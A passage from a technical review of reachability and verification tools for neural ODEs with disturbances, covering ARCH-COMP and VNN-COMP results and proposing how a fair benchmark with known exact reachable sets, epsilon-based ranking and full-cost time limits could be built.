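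Both tools used a matrix exponential for the linear blocks, so this test compares how they store sets, not how they solve nonlinear neural ODEs. NNV also handled all the other layers for TNODEV, and it is unclear whether the 0.83 seconds include that work. If they do not, the 200-fold speed advantage comes from comparing part of one analysis with the whole of another.

None of these tests includes a disturbance. The 2020 comparison of Ariadne, Flow\* and CORA does, but its ten systems have short formulas and no neural networks.

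### What the competitions test

Two annual competitions cover related problems. One of them, ARCH-COMP, tests tools for continuous and hybrid systems, and has a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 problems in that category for five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. In all 12, the network is the controller, and none of the physical systems is a neural ODE. The 2026 edition had four tools and 12 problems of the same kind.

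The car problem with a tiny acceleration error appears in both years. A network with 500 hidden neurons has to steer the car into a goal region within 10 seconds. In 2025, CORA took 8.1 seconds to prove that the car arrives. But even if the controller corrected nothing, the error could move the car by at most 0.005, while the goal region allows 0.2 in its narrower direction. An error of 0.007, as for the large water tank network, could move it by 0.35. Success on this problem is therefore weak evidence that a tool can handle abstraction error.

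immrax came closer to a neural ODE than the other tools. It cannot hold a controller's output constant between updates, so it analysed each problem as if the network acted at every moment. For the car, this gives a system of four equations, two of which are network outputs, with a disturbance added to one of those two. The change makes it a different problem, though. According to the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, immrax's results differed from the others' on two of the 12 problems for this reason.

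In ARCH-COMP's category for nonlinear equations, the problem of a car following a planned path has a more demanding disturbance, but the car's equations contain no neural network.

Each task in VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, consists of a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). This format has no differential equation, so a neural ODE can enter only in discretised form or as a condition on N itself.

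The 2026 edition kept this format. None of the benchmarks described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* is a neural ODE with a disturbance, although the report does not yet describe a new benchmark on nonlinear cruise control. Two of the others cover neighbouring problems:

- LSNC-ReLU replaces the equations of a simplified drone with a small ReLU network and asks whether a controller stabilises it. The description mentions no bound on the replacement's error, so a proof would apply to the network and not necessarily to the drone.
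- LinearizeNN asks whether a network controller stays within a fixed margin of a linear model in each region. This is the same kind of task as certifying an abstraction error, except that here the network is the original and the linear model replaces it.

VNN-COMP therefore tests the certification step, but no known problem in either competition requires tools to go on to compute reachable sets for x' = N(x) + d(t) with a realistic ε. In VNN-COMP's 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN came first, NNV fifth and CORA sixth, but these scores measure how well a tool analyses ordinary networks, not how well it computes such reachable sets.

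The competition also suggests that the missing software could be written quickly. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months.

### What a fair benchmark would need

A benchmark for disturbed neural ODEs should include systems whose exact reachable sets are known. Otherwise, a tool that misses reachable states can look precise. VNN-COMP already includes tasks with known answers. In the regular track of *VNN-COMP 2026*, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

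The oscillator that starts at rest would be a good first test, because a tool that treats the disturbance as constant would fail it by returning a single point at time 10π.

Larger nonlinear tests with known answers are also possible. With one state variable, holding the disturbance at −ε and at ε gives the exact lower and upper limits for any Lipschitz network. One can take n such networks, giving z' = N(z) + d with no connection between the components, and then mix the variables with an invertible matrix T. The new state x = Tz obeys

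x' = T·N(T⁻¹x) + Td.

The tool receives a single neural ODE in n connected variables, but the exact reachable set is still a box transformed by T. The designer can vary the number of variables, the number of neurons and the type of activation separately, which none of the published comparisons did. These systems would not test how a tool handles nonlinear interactions between variables, so the benchmark would also need trained networks.

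A comparison of the tools should include several trained networks for each system, since training can matter more than size. In the 2025 ARCH-COMP tests, CORA verified two controllers with the same architecture for the same robot. It took 423 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the controller with standard training, but only 2 seconds to verify the one trained for robustness.

The largest ε for which a tool can prove a given safety property within a time limit would be a better basis than set size for comparing tools that use balls, boxes and zonotopes. It does not depend on the shape of the sets, and an engineer can read directly from it how accurate a network has to be. All tools would need the same initial set and the same norm for ε, and statistical tools would need a separate ranking based on their confidence for the whole tube.

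The time limit should cover all the computation a tool relies on, including any preliminary tube computed by another tool. If the task includes building the abstraction, the limit should also cover training and certification, and the time for later runs that reuse the abstraction should be reported separately.

Developers should choose the settings for their own tools. Kaulen and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2025, developers had to choose them before the organisers published the final test sets, which prevents tuning to individual problems. The organisers also ran every tool on hardware of equal cost and let each team choose a machine with or without a graphics processor. Under those rules, GoTube would have had suitable hardware, and its developers could have chosen a smaller tolerance.
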